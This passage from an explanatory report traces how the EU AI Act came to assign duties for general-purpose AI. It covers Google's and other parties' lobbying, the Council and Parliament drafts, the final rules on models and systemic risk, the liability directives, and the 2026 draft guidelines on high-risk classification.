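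The cloud company now keeps some duties when a customer turns the company's system into a high-risk one. Article 25(2) ends the company's role as provider only for "that specific AI system" and requires it to cooperate with the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specified that this cooperation includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It also added AI models by name to Article 25(4), which requires a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to set out the necessary information and assistance in a written agreement. These rules come close to what the recruitment firm needs.

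Article 25(2) contains a large exception to the duty to cooperate, which does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A cloud company could put this prohibition in its terms and still profit from recruiters who ignore it. Article 25(4) contains no similar exception, so a supplier whose model ends up in a hiring system might still need an agreement, but a small firm would have to negotiate it with a supplier that has prohibited this use of its model.

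Draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 limit when a provider can rely on a disclaimer. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the provider of a general-purpose system would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. If those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable, simply prohibiting them would not prevent the system from counting as high-risk. A cloud company that forbids use in hiring in its terms but describes CV screening in its instructions could therefore have the full duties of a provider itself.

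Deployers have more duties under Article 26 than under the old Article 29. The recruitment firm must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, keep logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. Employers that use such systems at work must also inform their staff beforehand. The postponement to December 2027 also covers these duties.

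Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that ranks applicants with AI has to do the assessment, but an ordinary recruitment firm does not. EDRi had wanted one from every deployer of a high-risk system. The 2026 amendments let deployers reuse parts of the impact assessment they already make under data protection law.

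### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed the liability law that Google had warned about, the AI Liability Directive. It would still have required claimants to show fault rather than introducing strict liability. But courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output.

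In its liability paper, Google had opposed a general easing of the burden of proof but accepted an exception where a particular AI system's properties would make it unreasonably hard for victims to prove what caused the harm. The Commission's draft set a similar condition for systems that were not high-risk, letting courts presume the causal link only if proving it was excessively difficult. For high-risk systems, the draft favored claimants more than Google had wanted.

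The directive never became law. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among the legislators. Google got the outcome it preferred, though the official reason was not the harm to innovation that Google had predicted.

Google did worse on the other half of the liability reform, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. The directive extends strict liability to software, including AI, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not an unfair rejection. If the recruitment firm's system ranked an applicant too low, the applicant would still have to rely mainly on discrimination law and national rules on fault, and might have to show whether the firm or the cloud company caused the error.

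## Whether general-purpose AI should carry duties of its own

The 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose AI. According to Council minutes quoted by Schyns, the Commission had thought a definition unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated". The cloud company in the recruitment example therefore had no duties under the high-risk rules. Legislators first considered exempting general-purpose models, then treating some of them as high-risk, and finally wrote separate rules for them.

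### A law built on purposes

The 2021 proposal's requirements for high-risk systems assumed that a provider knew what its system was for. The training data had to suit the people on whom the system was meant to be used. The system had to be accurate enough for its intended purpose, and the provider had to identify the risks of using it for that purpose and of foreseeable misuse.

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) gives the example of two image recognition systems, one for detecting skin cancer and one for finding potholes. The maker of the first can collect pictures of many skin types and count the tumours the system misses, and the maker of the second can test it at night and in the rain. But if one model can do both jobs and many others, its maker cannot put together a test set that covers them all. It also cannot name an acceptable error rate, because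 missing a tumour is much worse than missing a pothole. Boine and Rolnick's *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) compares fitting such systems into the law to putting a square peg in a round hole.

### Two complaints about the same gap

Google filed its response to the proposal on 15 July 2021, according to *Policy perspectives*, its list of submissions to governments. Johnson did not report why Google thought makers of general-purpose AI would find it difficult or impossible to comply, but the most likely reason is that such AI has no single intended purpose.

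The proposed rules did not mention Google's general-purpose products, but the New Statesman suggested that the company complained because it feared being covered by accident, for example through what a customer did with its model. The magazine also reported that Google had welcomed the risk-based approach as "an appropriate balance" and was happy to provide information to show that deployers were complying, but wanted no further obligations. The article does not name the document in which Google said this, so it may not have been the 2021 filing.

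The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, also wanted the law to deal with general-purpose AI, but its aim was to keep such systems from escaping scrutiny. It published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August, less than three weeks after Google filed. One of the paper's examples was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that often wrote sentences linking Muslims to shootings, bombs and murder.

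The Future of Life Institute set out its case more fully in May 2022. It argued that a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products built on it, and that the companies selling those products, many of them small and European, would be responsible for a system they had not made. It cited a warning from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, that these companies might find compliance impossible.

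Google argued that the maker of a general-purpose system could not meet the duties, while the institute argued that the customer could not. Both could be right, since compliance may require both the maker's knowledge of the model and the customer's knowledge of its use.

The institute proposed that makers of general-purpose systems assess foreseeable misuse, register the systems in the EU database and have an outside body check them before sale. The systems would have to meet the requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, but the other high-risk requirements only "to the fullest extent possible". With that qualification the institute conceded part of Google's argument, but it still concluded that makers should do as much as they could, while Google concluded that they should have no such obligations.

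### From the Slovenian text to the French plan

In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added an article on general-purpose AI to the Council's first compromise text. The article would have placed few duties on the makers of such systems. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told the New Statesman that it "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers", who probably could not see or fix the details of the underlying model.

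France took over the chair in January 2022 and began to reconsider the article. In April, Marian Croak, the Google vice president overseeing its work on responsible AI, told a Politico summit sponsored by Google that "the balance of responsibility between users, deployers and providers" had to be "better distinguished". Schyns took this to mean that only companies adapting a general model to a high-risk task should have to comply. That interpretation goes further than Croak's quoted words, but it fits Google's request for a "deployer" category. Two of Parliament's negotiators, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, also took part in the summit.

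France presented its own text on 13 May, which would have required makers of general-purpose AI to document their systems, meet some of the standards for high-risk systems, and give information to the companies building on them. Makers could have assessed their own compliance. Benifei called the text an improvement but wanted all the Act's requirements to apply, and objected to the exemption for small and medium-sized companies. Edwards pointed out that makers could withhold confidential business information, which "could pretty much render this duty non-existent".

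Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the director general of DIGITALEUROPE, objected for the opposite reason. She told the New Statesman that most customers would not use general-purpose AI for anything high-risk, and some estimates put the cost of compliance at €100,000 to €300,000 for a single piece of software. According to minutes of a Council meeting on 17 May, some national governments welcomed the French plan and others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the regulation.

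### Google's paper of July 2022

Google told the Commission that the French plan "completely shifts the burden to GPAI [general-purpose AI] providers". On 11 July 2022 it also sent the Commission "Feedback on general purpose AI systems", a paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through a freedom of information request. The paper repeats one argument from the 2021 filing, but the two documents responded to different drafts.

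| Point | 2021 filing, as Johnson described it | July 2022 paper, as Schyns quotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft under discussion | The Commission's proposal, with no rules for general-purpose AI | The Council's text, to which France had added duties for its makers |
| Whether makers can comply | Difficult or impossible under the rules as drafted | "Difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for data governance, human oversight and transparency |
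| Whether general-purpose AI is high-risk | Johnson reports nothing on this | Not in itself |
| Who is responsible for a customer's changes | The "deployer" who makes them | Schyns quotes nothing on this |

Google made its claim easier to check by naming three requirements. It had a good case on human oversight, because that depends on how the customer organises its work. Edwards agreed that this would be "an extremely tough duty" for makers of general-purpose AI, but added that deployers could not do much on their own either. On data governance, a maker cannot ensure that its data represent the people affected by a use it does not know about, but it chose the data, and its customers usually can't inspect them. Google's case was weakest on transparency, since it had reportedly offered to supply information.

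Other opponents of the plan made similar arguments that autumn. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which then chaired the Council, that without knowing a tool's purpose "there is no way of being able to comply" with the high-risk requirements. In the paper that criticised the definition of AI, the US government also called such duties "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". BSA, a software trade association created by Microsoft, circulated a letter against the proposals and asked small companies to sign it. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because exempting the makers of general-purpose AI would leave small companies with the work of complying.

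Ten civil society organisations, including EDRi, answered in October with a letter that the Future of Life Institute published. They wanted makers and deployers to share responsibility "according to their level of control, resources and capabilities", as quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). Mozilla (2022) also favoured sharing the duties, but warned that putting the full burden on people who publish open-source models could encourage them to keep their models closed to public scrutiny.

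### The Council's postponement

Under the position the Council adopted in December 2022, a general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. To make this workable, the Council said to read "intended purpose" in those requirements as "possible use", according to Muller's statement to the German Bundestag. This solved the drafting problem but made the requirements harder to apply in practice, because a language model has a great many possible uses.

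The Council left the details to the Commission, which would first have to consult and assess the likely effects. Schyns estimated that this would take at least a year and a half and called it a win for Big Tech. Google and its allies did gain time, but the Council had rejected their main argument, that the makers of general-purpose AI should not carry the duties for high-risk systems unless they sold it for a high-risk use.

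The text also let makers avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in their terms. Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act and Foundation Models* complained that companies could give up responsibility through "a boilerplate legal disclaimer". The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, July 2023) made the same objection.

### Foundation models and the lobbying of 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT days before the Council adopted its position, and the public attention it drew changed the debate in Parliament. In March 2023 Benifei and his co-negotiator, Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Voss replied that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all".

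Parliament dropped the idea and in June adopted Article 28b, which covered "foundation models", a term Stanford University researchers had introduced for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Makers of these models would have had to show the authorities how they dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks, whatever the model's eventual use. Makers of generative models would also have had to tell people that the content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

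A separate Stanford study found that companies largely did not meet these draft requirements and rarely disclosed enough about their data and computing power. No law yet required them to comply, so this doesn't prove that they couldn't.

Much of the evidence about the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate influence on EU policy. Schyns counted 1,012 recorded meetings on AI with members of Parliament. Google had 28, compared with 18 for the European consumer organisation BEUC and 14 for Microsoft. Companies and trade associations together accounted for 56 percent of the meetings.

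Google's share of the meetings counted is less than 3 percent, and the count has gaps beyond those left by voluntary reporting. Some of the negotiators who had to report their meetings did so only after the campaigners contacted them, and the Identity and Democracy group reported none. Members' assistants, who often draft the amendments, had no duty to report. The count also covers AI in general, so some of Google's meetings may not have concerned general-purpose AI or even the AI Act.

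*Byte by byte*, a later report by Corporate Europe Observatory, found another 277 recorded meetings in 2023, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year. Google had ten of them, more than any other organisation, and civil society groups had twelve in total.

Google's papers show that in September 2023 it told national governments the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses". It also called the summary of copyrighted material "unnecessary and difficult to implement".

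In October 2023 the negotiators were considering separate tiers of duties for more capable and more widely used models. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) argued that computing power, the amount of training data and the number of users were poor measures of risk. It pointed out that two models could take the same computing power to train even if only one company had checked its data for bias and tested its model. Developers were also finding ways to get better performance from less computing power, for instance by training a small model on the behaviour of a larger one, so a threshold based on computing power could miss a small but dangerous model.

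Google preferred testing what models can do, which it compared to crash-testing a car rather than inspecting how the factory made it. The comparison is good, but it partly weakens Google's case because carmakers must pass official crash tests, whereas Google wanted voluntary codes to settle the details and admitted that suitable tests were "not commonly established". In its example of the two models, Google also overlooked that a threshold can be used to decide whose models need testing without treating them all as equally dangerous.

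Google's strongest support came from governments. On 10 November 2023 the talks stalled because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). France hoped that Mistral AI would compete with American companies, and Germany hoped the same of Aleph Alpha, so it is hard to say how much Google's lobbying contributed.

### The rules for models in the final Act

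In December 2023, the negotiators agreed to separate the model from any system built on it. A chatbot, for example, is a system built on a language model. High-risk duties still depend on the system's purpose, but the makers of general-purpose models now have duties even if nobody uses their models for anything high-risk.

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing for the authorities;
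- inform companies that build the model into their own systems about its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) explains that providers of free and open-source models need only meet the two requirements on copyright and training content, unless their models pose a systemic risk. Systemic risk is roughly the risk that a very capable model causes large-scale harm across the EU, for example to public health or safety.

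Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. The Act lets providers do the adversarial testing themselves, which Google had wanted.

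Article 51 presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. For a typical language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations and falls just below the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 1.8 × 10^25 and exceeds it.

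The calculation does not measure how the model behaves, as Google had objected, but a company can do it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. To allow for errors, the Act lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering benchmark results, the number of users and other criteria.

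### The Code of Practice

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act describes them only broadly, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice that providers can follow to show compliance until European standards exist. Google had called for a code in its October 2023 paper, but it wanted one for the most advanced models, as an alternative to detailed legal requirements, whereas the final Code explains how to meet duties that are already law.

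The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Later that month Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that the company would sign it but remained concerned that the Act and Code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google's specific concerns as requirements that go beyond EU copyright law, approval delays, and demands to reveal trade secrets. OpenAI also planned to sign, while Meta refused.

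Google's signature suggests that it considered duties at the level of the model workable, although in 2023 it had argued for regulating only high-risk uses. Signing did not mean that Google had come to agree with the rules, since a company that refuses has the same legal duties and must find another way to show that it meets them. The signature also does not refute Google's 2021 claim, which concerned the high-risk requirements, since Articles 53 and 55 do not require a provider to prove that its model is suitable for hiring or medicine.

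### The 2026 draft guidelines

The rules for models did not settle when a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot or office assistant, counts as high-risk. On 19 May 2026 the Commission issued draft guidelines on this question, more than three months late. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) found that the guidelines' examples, which fill over 130 pages, suggest the high-risk rules would apply broadly.

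Because the draft limits disclaimers, a general-purpose system may count as intended for high-risk uses unless its provider clearly excludes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against providers that market their systems broadly, many of which advertise uses in recruitment, legal research or public administration.

This largely addresses the complaint about disclaimers that Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute made in 2023. It also limits Google's argument that general-purpose systems are not high-risk in themselves. A provider could still rely on that argument, but it could lose customers if it consistently excluded high-risk uses.

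The guidelines would not bind courts, but in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects them to become a benchmark. The Commission took comments until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. It is unclear whether Google sent any. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which lists Commission guidance up to at least 20 July, still describes the text as a draft. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version.
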